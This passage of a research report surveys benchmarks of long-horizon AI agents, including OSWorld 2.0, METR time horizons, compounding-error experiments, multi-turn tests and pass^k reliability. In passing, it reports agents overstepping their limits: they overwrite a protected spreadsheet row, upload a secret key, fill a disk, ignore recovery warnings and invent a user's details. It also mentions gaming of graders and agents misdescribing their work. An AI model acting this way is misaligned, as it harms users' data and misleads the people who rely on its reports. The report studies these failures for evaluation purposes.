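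The models are different too. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 have come out since. The best score at release was 20.6%, and newer agents probably do better. But the comparison with the first OSWorld uses the same model. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the old tasks and 20.6% on the new ones, so the drop came from the tasks.

A larger turn limit would not have helped much. Opus 4.8 used about a fifth of its 500 turns on average, and GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500. More thinking helped a little, but *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that each extra point at the top of the range took 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the completion rate gives about $350 per finished workflow for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5, not including the cost of checking which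 attempts succeeded.

### Longer tasks and lower scores

Completion rates fell as the workflows got longer. On tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24%. On tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, no model in this comparison completed more than 10%, and none completed any task longer than that. Each band contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear.

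Length only partly explains which tasks are hard for agents, though. The researchers also rated each task by the average partial score of five models, calling it "easy" above 70% and "hard" below 30%. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard. But 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also hard, and only 11% of those short tasks were easy. For example, a person can close a pop-up that drifts across the screen in a second. In a travel-booking task, agents saw the close button in a screenshot and decided to click it, but the pop-up had moved by the time the click landed.

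Agents failed mostly because they lost constraints from the instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they worked, or guessed when they should have asked the user, rather than because of trouble with clicking or writing code. In a purchase-order task, a chat message replaces one of the rules while the agent is busy with a different request, and another later revises the budget and vendor conditions. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. On the reimbursement claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence but submitted the claim with errors in the details of the daily allowances and attachments.

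The agents also did little to catch such mistakes. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7% of each model's activity. We can't tell from that figure how many errors more checking would have caught, but a final review should catch mistakes like wrong fields in a submitted form.

Some attempts did harm that the completion score doesn't capture. One agent uploaded a code repository without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. A third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Across 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by changing an application's data directly. Bypassing the interface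 isn't always harmful, but it can skip the warnings and checks that the interface provides.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

OSWorld 2.0 gives one score for a fixed set of tasks. METR's time horizon, introduced in the first section, instead measures how long a task can take a person before an agent's chance of completing it falls to 50%.

Once it has human times for its tasks, METR gives the agent six separate attempts at each one, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for attempts that gamed the grader and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line showing a success rate close to 100% for very short tasks and falling towards zero for very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from four to eight.

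In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the part in brackets equals 1 when *p* is 0.5, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, the part in brackets is 1/4.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

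The same curve puts the 99% horizon at around 30 seconds, though this is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the estimate shows that an agent with a two-hour horizon is dependable only on much shorter tasks.

Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore too pessimistic for a firm whose work resembles the first group, while a firm whose work resembles the second would find the agent useless.

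### The latest estimates

The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The fourth comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

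| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so the January figures are approximate. GPT-5's horizon is also more than an hour longer here than in the original estimate, though the model had not changed. METR had changed its task set and testing software, and it attributes most such shifts to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

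The intervals widen quickly as the horizons grow, and for Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than 12 times the lower end. METR needs failures as well as successes to fit a curve that shows where an agent's limit lies, but Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set.

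The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis without treating those times as exact. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate changed much less, with the horizons' doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation.

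METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is second-hand and rounded, so it is better evidence that task length has kept growing than that Astra's figure is 40 hours rather than 25 or 60.

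Time horizons measured on software tasks are a poor guide to how agents do on desktop work. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026. If that horizon applied to desktop work, the later Opus 4.8 should have completed well over half of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, whose median length is 1.6 hours, but it completed a fifth. Strict scoring and the need to work from screenshots probably explain some of the gap. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

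### Which tool calls bring new evidence?

Completion rates and time horizons don't measure whether an agent worked sensibly. Liu and colleagues designed TAE-Bench, the source of the expense audit in the first section, to measure this as well. For each of its 191 tasks, several people worked out the answer separately, and the researchers pooled the facts, intermediate results and file changes that the solutions relied on. They arranged these into an evidence graph, which shows how each piece supports the others. The graphs contain 11,846 pieces of evidence, or about 62 per task.

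A tool call counts as effective if it is the first to find a piece of evidence in the graph, or if it produces something that such a call then uses. Enlarging a blurry receipt would count if the agent then read the total from the enlarged picture. Calls that fail, repeat earlier work or add nothing do not count. The effective interaction rate is the share of an agent's calls that are effective, averaged over the tasks it solved.

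| Model | Routine tasks: effective calls | Routine tasks: calls per task | Strategic tasks: effective calls | Strategic tasks: calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 14.7 | 52.4% | 26.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.9% | 14.9 | 60.6% | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.6% | 17.8 | 46.2% | 34.2 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 50.7% | 32.9 | 33.9% | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% | 50.8 | 22.3% | 92.7 |

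All 27 models had lower accuracy and a lower effective rate on the strategic tasks, where the agent has to work out something unstated. This fits OSWorld 2.0, where agents also struggled most with information they had not been given.

Efficiency and accuracy don't always go together. Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategic tasks, but Kimi needed more than twice as many calls. Sol had the highest effective rate of the five on these tasks but solved only 22. An agent with a low rate can also have a good approach. On an image-based geometry puzzle, only eight of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 35 calls were effective, but it found the right answer by building complete candidate shapes and comparing each one with the picture. The older Kimi-K3 made 64 calls, five of them effective, and submitted an answer that conflicted with its own measurements.

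The measure gives no new credit for finding the same fact again with a different tool, so an agent that double-checks a receipt can look less efficient than one that relies on its first reading. Results from the office test and OSWorld 2.0 both suggest that agents check too little. A buyer comparing two agents with similar accuracy might reasonably prefer the one that wastes fewer calls, but a developer who trained an agent to maximise this rate could make it check even less.

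### What separates nearly solved tasks from hard ones

The tasks that agents now do well have a stated goal and come with the information the agent needs. The office tasks are like this, as are METR's original software tasks, some of which take people many hours. Toolathlon, also known as Tool Decathlon, is harder in one respect, because agents can lose information as they move between applications. Liu and colleagues describe it as requiring agents to carry information and intermediate results between file systems, communication tools and business applications.

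On OSWorld 2.0, agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to infer something unstated, keep track of many items, settle a conflict between sources or respond to a change partway through. An agent can perform every action in such a task correctly and still complete the wrong version of it. Longer workflows give agents more chances to make this mistake, which may be part of why completion rates fall with length.

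Models also struggle with work that has no checkable answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same generation of models could finish a week of software work, so more time alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

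The same job can fall on either side of this line. Auditing expenses is close to the solved kind if every receipt is legible, the rules are written down and the claims are final before the agent starts. It is much closer to the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 if staff change their claims by email, only a manager knows the exceptions, or the agent must decide which missing receipts to ask about. A firm could move some of its work to the easier side by closing claims on a fixed date and writing the exceptions into the policy.

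## Why do high scores on single steps fail to predict success on long tasks?

The agents on OSWorld 2.0 had little trouble clicking, typing or writing code, yet the best of them completed only a fifth of the workflows. Part of the reason is that a task with hundreds of steps gives an agent hundreds of chances to make a mistake, so an error rate that barely affects a short test can make the agent fail a long one. But this doesn't explain every result. In some experiments, models did much worse on long tasks than their single-step accuracy implied, while in other tests agents made many mistakes and still finished.

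### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. Suppose also that its accuracy never changes, that a mistake on one step doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for *t* steps it is:

success over *t* steps = *p*^*t*

To find how long a task the agent can complete with probability *s*, set *p*^*t* equal to *s* and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives *t* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so:

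*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) estimates how long a task a model can manage by dividing the logarithm of the target success rate by the logarithm of the model's accuracy on one step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (−0.693 / −0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps.

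| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds of success | Steps at 95% success | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0 | close to 0% |
| 95% | 14 | 1 | close to 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 5 | 4% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 10 | 20% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 51 | 73% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 513 | 97% |

The last column uses 318 steps because Claude Opus 4.7 averaged that many tool calls per task in one OSWorld 2.0 setup. At that length, the agent with 99% accuracy nearly always fails and the one with 99.9% usually succeeds. A single-turn test with 200 questions would show little difference between them, since the first agent would get about two questions wrong and the second would probably get none.

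The 95% column is closer to what most employers would want. By this formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete only about five steps in a row 95% of the time. To complete 318 steps that reliably, it would need to get 99.98% of steps right.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies one accuracy to every task, but an agent's accuracy varies from task to task. An agent might make no mistakes on half of its tasks and get 98% of steps right on the harder half, for an average of 99%. If each task takes 318 steps, the formula predicts that the agent will complete 4% of them. It would complete about half, because all its mistakes fall in the harder tasks. Two agents with the same average accuracy per step can therefore have very different success rates.

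GPT-5's success rate seems to fall more gradually as tasks get longer than it would if errors arrived at a constant rate. With a constant error rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time would be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, whatever the rate. METR's original estimates of these lengths for GPT-5 are 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which are 5.5 times apart. The comparison is loose because METR measures length by the time a human needs, not by the number of steps. The gradual fall would make sense if GPT-5 finds some long tasks easy and some short ones hard.

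The formula also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. On BrowseComp, an agent can try again after a fruitless search, and the best agents answer about 90% of the questions. Success on a long task depends on how often an agent makes a mistake that it doesn't repair. If it goes wrong on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. Single-turn benchmarks don't measure this ability to recover. Some mistakes can't be undone, however, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

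That leaves the assumption that accuracy stays the same from the first step to the last. Sinha and colleagues tested it directly.

### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). An agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then compare the options. It could make a perfect plan and still misread the price of the thirtieth flight. The researchers wanted to know how many steps models can carry out correctly when they already have the plan and knowledge they need.

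Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The list stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model only had to keep track of the total, which it had written down in the previous turn.

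The main experiment used seven open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have reached turn 69 before its chance of making no errors fell to 50%. For that chance to fall to 50% by turn 15, its accuracy would have to be about 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step. The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on, so the models were getting worse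 at the addition itself.

Separate tests of each skill would not have predicted this. When the researchers asked only for a word's number, or only for the sum of two numbers, the models remained nearly perfect over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when the models kept a running total of numbers supplied directly. The large drop came when they had to both look up a number and update the total. An agent could score well on separate tests of reading receipts and filling in spreadsheets, yet lose track of where it is in the task when it has to do both for an hour.

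### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, since many models use information less reliably when there is a lot of it. The models might also have been responding to their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation history with a set containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

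Both explanations were partly right. Even with a completely correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which must be an effect of length. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the history without lengthening it, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. This probably happens because language models learn to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

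Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. They made more mistakes when it contained errors, so larger size did not solve that problem.

Qwen3 models did much better when the researchers repeated the experiment with thinking enabled, a mode trained with reinforcement learning in which the models reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

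The researchers also tried some simpler remedies:

- **Deleting old turns** helped, and the shorter the remaining history, the longer the model lasted. This suits a running total, because the latest answer contains everything the model needs. An agent auditing expenses would have to keep the policy and its list of finished receipts.
- **Asking the model to recheck its total** gave mixed results. The Gemma 3 models improved in early turns, but all the checking filled their context sooner and they then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
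- **Taking a majority vote** among several answers brought only a small gain.

Adding up numbers is very different from operating a company's software, so the researchers also checked another group's notes on failures from three tests of agents, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks. These figures depend on judgement calls, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try. Still, the results suggest the problem isn't confined to arithmetic.

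All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main results come from models tested without reasoning. The 15-turn figure is therefore out of date, and applying it to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would be a mistake. The experiment is still useful because anyone can repeat it on a newer model by planting errors in the history and checking whether later steps get worse.

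### When short tests understate progress

Sinha and colleagues use the formula for compounding errors to argue that language models can manage longer tasks as their accuracy improves, although people often cite compounding errors as a reason to doubt that they ever will. When accuracy is already high, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without error is roughly 0.693 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can complete at those odds.

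When an agent's success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75% and 99.875%, the length of task it has an even chance of completing roughly doubles each time, from 69 steps to about 138, 277 and 554. On a chart of benchmark scores, however, each gain is half the size of the last, so progress seems to be slowing. A developer who looked only at the short test might stop investing just as the agent was becoming useful.

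The researchers found large differences of this kind among the leading models of 2025. They put many words into a single message, rather than one per turn, and looked for the most words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The models could reason before answering. The last column below uses the formula to calculate the constant accuracy per step that would produce each result.

| Model | Steps completed | Implied accuracy per step |
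|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the implied difference in per-step accuracy is less than a fifth of a percentage point. In a test of 1,000 separate additions, Gemini would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none. The step counts are approximate because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples for each leading model.

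Reasoning made an even larger difference than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. In the turn-by-turn experiment, larger models also lasted considerably longer than smaller ones that were just as accurate on the first step, so a first-step test would not have shown the benefit of size.

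A short test can therefore make an agent look ready for long tasks when it still makes errors often enough to fail them. It can also hide a large improvement from one model to another. Both problems occur because short tests measure small error rates too coarsely.

But very low error rates on simple steps don't guarantee success on real tasks. GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers, but the later GPT-5.5 completed only 13% of OSWorld 2.0 workflows, with about 150 tool calls per task. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out much of what makes such work hard. It supplies the plan, whereas an agent doing real work has to decide what the steps are. The test's steps are also all alike, and each has one correct answer.

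### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

Wang and colleagues studied longer tasks in which the agent must also do the planning. Their benchmark, HORIZON, released in April 2026, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks and collected 3,132 trajectories, 1,995 of which failed.

The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several short tasks into one. For example, a web agent might have to find out what customers think of a brush, then look up the cost of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order. For web and operating-system tasks, they began with short tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. This ensures that the short versions are possible,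 but it also slightly exaggerates the decline on longer tasks, because some of the trial successes were probably luck.

As tasks got longer, success rates held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The length at which they dropped depended on the kind of work. Web agents failed much more often after tasks became only slightly longer, while agents working with operating systems and databases lasted longer. In those three areas, the two models also had much closer scores once both were failing most tasks. A comparison on very long tasks could therefore miss a real difference between models, as could one on very short tasks.

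The robot tasks had the steepest decline. These are average success rates over three runs, from the shortest tasks to the longest:

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

Compounding errors alone can't produce a fall this steep. Even if the longest tasks had consisted of ten short ones in a row, independent errors would have left GPT-5-mini with a success rate of about 46%. Joining the tasks must have made each part harder. In one trajectory, for example, an agent picked up a cube, then tried to pick up a second with the same gripper while still holding the first. Either action would have been fine by itself. The model also had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't notice and correct the problem. The standard deviation between runs was as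 high as 23 points, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall decline.

To find out why agents failed, the researchers sorted failures into seven types. A single failure can belong to more than one.

| Failure type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Misses a change or an error around it | A command fails for lack of permission, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
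| Instruction | Misreads the request or follows only part of it | It should leave the user's own files alone but changes every file |
| False assumption | Treats a guess as a fact | It invents a name and email address to complete a form |
| Planning error | Chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | It deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Overlooks an instruction that is still in its context | It filters for new products but later adds a refurbished one to the cart |
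| History error accumulation | Builds on an earlier mistake | An early table includes deleted records, which inflates every later total |
| Memory limitation | Loses information that no longer fits in its context | Earlier figures drop out before it can compare them |

Wang and colleagues consider the last three types mostly specific to long tasks. The others also occur in short tasks but tend to do more damage in long ones.

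A language model did most of the sorting. To check it, two experts independently labelled the same 40 failures. Their agreement was 0.61 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with one human annotator on 40 failures was 0.84. This suggests that the model can apply one person's reading of the categories consistently, but that reading may not be correct, since the two experts disagreed fairly often.

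Planning errors were the most common type for both models, causing 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The second most common type was memory limitations for GPT-5-mini (18.3%, compared with 2.2% for Claude) and missed changes in the environment for Claude (32.5%). A chart caption in the paper gives the same figures for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is some doubt about which models they describe. Neither pair includes the strongest models of late 2026.

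The paper concludes that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone probably won't fix them. The first claim is plausible, since a longer task requires more planning and fills more of the context. But the breakdowns by domain and by model don't show how quickly the mix of failures changes with task length. Planning errors made up 94.9% of failures on robot tasks and 36.7% on operating-system tasks, so the mix depends heavily on the kind of task.

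The labels also seem to undercount compounding errors. History error accumulation accounts for 0.1% of operating-system failures, or about one trajectory, and none in the other areas. That is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' estimate that agents repeated or built on earlier mistakes in 20% to 48% of failures. The two groups most likely labelled similar events differently. If an agent makes a bad plan and follows it for fifty steps, a judge looking for the original cause will label the failure a planning error.

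In one web trajectory, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order and also visit a shop's video games section. It opened the order page but left for the games section without reading the total, and later did the same again. At step 32 it found the correct total, $365.42, but decided to visit the games section once more before reporting it. It was still there when it reached the 60-step limit, and it hadn't reported the total. The agent could read the page and click the right links, so it would have scored well on a test of single actions.

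### From one turn to several

The experiments described so far lengthened tasks by adding steps. Conversations are also difficult because the user makes new requests after the agent has done some of the work. Two 2026 benchmarks compare results for one user message and for several. In both, a "turn" is one exchange with the user.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted seven public tests of tool use, totaling 6,163 conversations, to a common format. The model chooses from a list of 20 tools, most of them distractions. Under strict scoring, a conversation counts as a success only if the model selects every tool correctly. The last column gives partial credit for the share of tools the model got right.

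| Model | Single-turn, strict | Multi-turn, strict | Multi-turn, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 8.3% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1% | 0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.5% | 0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 0% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 93.0% | 0% | 39.4% |

The last two rows show the effect of training a small model on about 390,000 examples of tool use. Its single-turn score rose by almost 30 points, to the highest in the comparison, but it still failed every multi-turn conversation. Training did improve its multi-turn performance in a way that strict scores don't capture. On the multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard, 50% of the trained model's attempts were still free of errors by the second turn, compared with only 3.3% before training.

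These results are much worse than compounding alone would produce. If each turn had been as easy as a single-turn test, about 40% of the original model's conversations and 86% of the fine-tuned model's should have gone two turns without a failure. The gap may be partly due to the difficulty of following a conversation, but Liang and colleagues also did not use the same tasks in single-turn and multi-turn form, and a turn in the longer conversations may have required more calls.

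The zero scores overstate how badly these models would do in practice. The multi-turn set is small, choosing one wrong tool fails a whole conversation, and the grader compares answers with a fixed list, so the model gets no chance to see an error and try again. The researchers also disabled reasoning or used versions of the models that do little of it. Sinha and colleagues found that models suffered most from their own mistakes under those conditions.

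*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning benchmark, makes a fairer comparison because it gives an agent the same tasks in single-turn and multi-turn versions. It provides 18 tools for finding trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. In the single-turn version, the agent receives all the traveller's requirements at once. In the multi-turn version, a second model plays the traveller and adds, changes or withdraws requirements over up to 15 turns. The agent uses the tools in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the conversation.

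A plan passes the strict test if it breaks no rules. The loose test requires a feasible trip but allows one missed request from the traveller and up to two planning flaws, such as an inconvenient route. The comparison used DeepSeek-V3.2. In the hardest set shown here, the traveller switches between two similar itineraries or asks the agent to merge them.

| Version | All tasks, loose | All tasks, strict | Two itineraries, loose |
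|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements in one message | 46.3% | 10.0% | 30% |
| Several messages, traveller points out errors | 40.0% | 10.8% | 20% |
| Several messages, traveller doesn't point out errors | 31.3% | 5.0% | 0% |

When the requirements were spread over a conversation and the traveller pointed out the agent's errors, the agent's score fell by about six points on the loose test and did not fall on the strict one. Without that help, its loose score fell by 15 points and its strict score halved. This fits the earlier point about recovery, since the same agent making the same kinds of mistakes does much better when prompted to fix them.

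Multi-turn plans did worst on requirements that affect the whole trip. Single-turn plans scored about ten points higher on average for things like visiting attractions during opening hours and in a sensible order. If a traveller moves a museum visit from Tuesday to Monday, the agent has to check whether the museum is open, and then whether lunch and the afternoon train still fit. Multi-turn plans did as well or better on self-contained requests, such as a hotel with free cancellation, because the agent could fix one item without changing the rest.

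Reasoning also helped in the multi-turn version, raising GPT-5.2's overall loose score from 13.3% to 45.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 18.5% to 40.0%. But even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 passed the strict test on at most 14% of tasks in any of the four hardest sets. Shen and colleagues compared the two forms of the task on only one model, and newer models may lose less when requirements arrive gradually. A travel company could check this with its own agent by giving it the same trips in both forms, with simulated customers who don't notice its mistakes.

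## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

A company that tests its AI travel agent once on each trip learns roughly how many of the trips the agent can plan, but not whether it would plan the same trip correctly again. Two attempts at one task can end differently because language models generate text partly at random, pages load at different speeds, and customers phrase the same request differently. In 2026 tests that repeated each task many times, models differed widely in consistency, even when their average scores were almost the same.

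### Three ways to count success

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times on one task, resetting the environment before each run, and *c* of the runs succeed. Three measures summarise the result:

- **pass@1**, the average success rate of a single attempt, is *c*/*n*.
- **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).
- **pass^k**, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

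C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the formula for pass^k gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. The tester calculates this share for each task and averages it over all tasks.

If an agent completes a refund in 7 of 10 runs, its pass@1 on that task is 70%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeed in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. All three fail in only one, so pass@3, which requires at least one success, is 119/120, or 99%.

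Cubing the success rate gives 34%, but this method overestimates on average when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row. If a tester runs it twice and squares the observed rate, the result will be 100% a quarter of the time, 25% half of the time and 0% otherwise, which averages 37.5%. The formula with combinations averages exactly 25%.

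Pass@1 doesn't measure whether an agent can repeat its successes. Suppose Agent A always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, while Agent B has a 50% chance of passing each task. Both average 50% on pass@1, but only Agent A is certain to pass a task again after passing it once.

| | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |

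Agent B has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a given task 20 times in a row. A firm could still use Agent A by finding out which tasks it passes and giving the rest to people, but somebody would have to check all of Agent B's work.

Agent B is more useful when results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent try 20 times and keep the version that works. Retrying is harder with an agent that changes business records. In a benchmark, every attempt starts from a clean copy of the database, but in a live system the first failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order.

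### τ-bench and its successors

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the test mentioned earlier in which a second model plays a customer. The agent works for an airline or an online shop, where it must follow a written policy and can use tools to read and change the database. The agent succeeds if the database is in the correct state at the end.

The benchmark's answer keys were less dependable than this method suggests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Some listed a wrong answer as correct, and others were ambiguous. A wrong answer key distorts pass^k especially badly, because an agent that handles the request properly every time is scored as failing every time.

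The successor τ²-bench lets the customer act as well as talk. For instance, a support agent that can't change a setting on a customer's phone has to explain the change, wait for the customer to make it, and check that it worked.

### 507 business tasks, 20 attempts each

*ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, the largest of these repeated tests. Its 507 tasks are set in five invented organisations: an online retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases but made up all the people and records.

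In one type of task, an employee asks the consulting firm's support desk for the rest of their onboarding courses. The agent has to check which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones, and keep the support ticket open until the employee finishes them. It fails if it enrols the employee twice in one course or closes the ticket early. Tasks average about four to nine actions, depending on the organisation, and the agent must follow a policy of up to 3,684 words.

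GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. The opening message is the same every time, but it often leaves out something the agent needs, and the simulated user reveals further facts only when the agent asks. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and looks for wrong, missing or extra changes. Thirty tasks also have a requirement for the agent's last message, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. On the other 477, an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the user and still pass.

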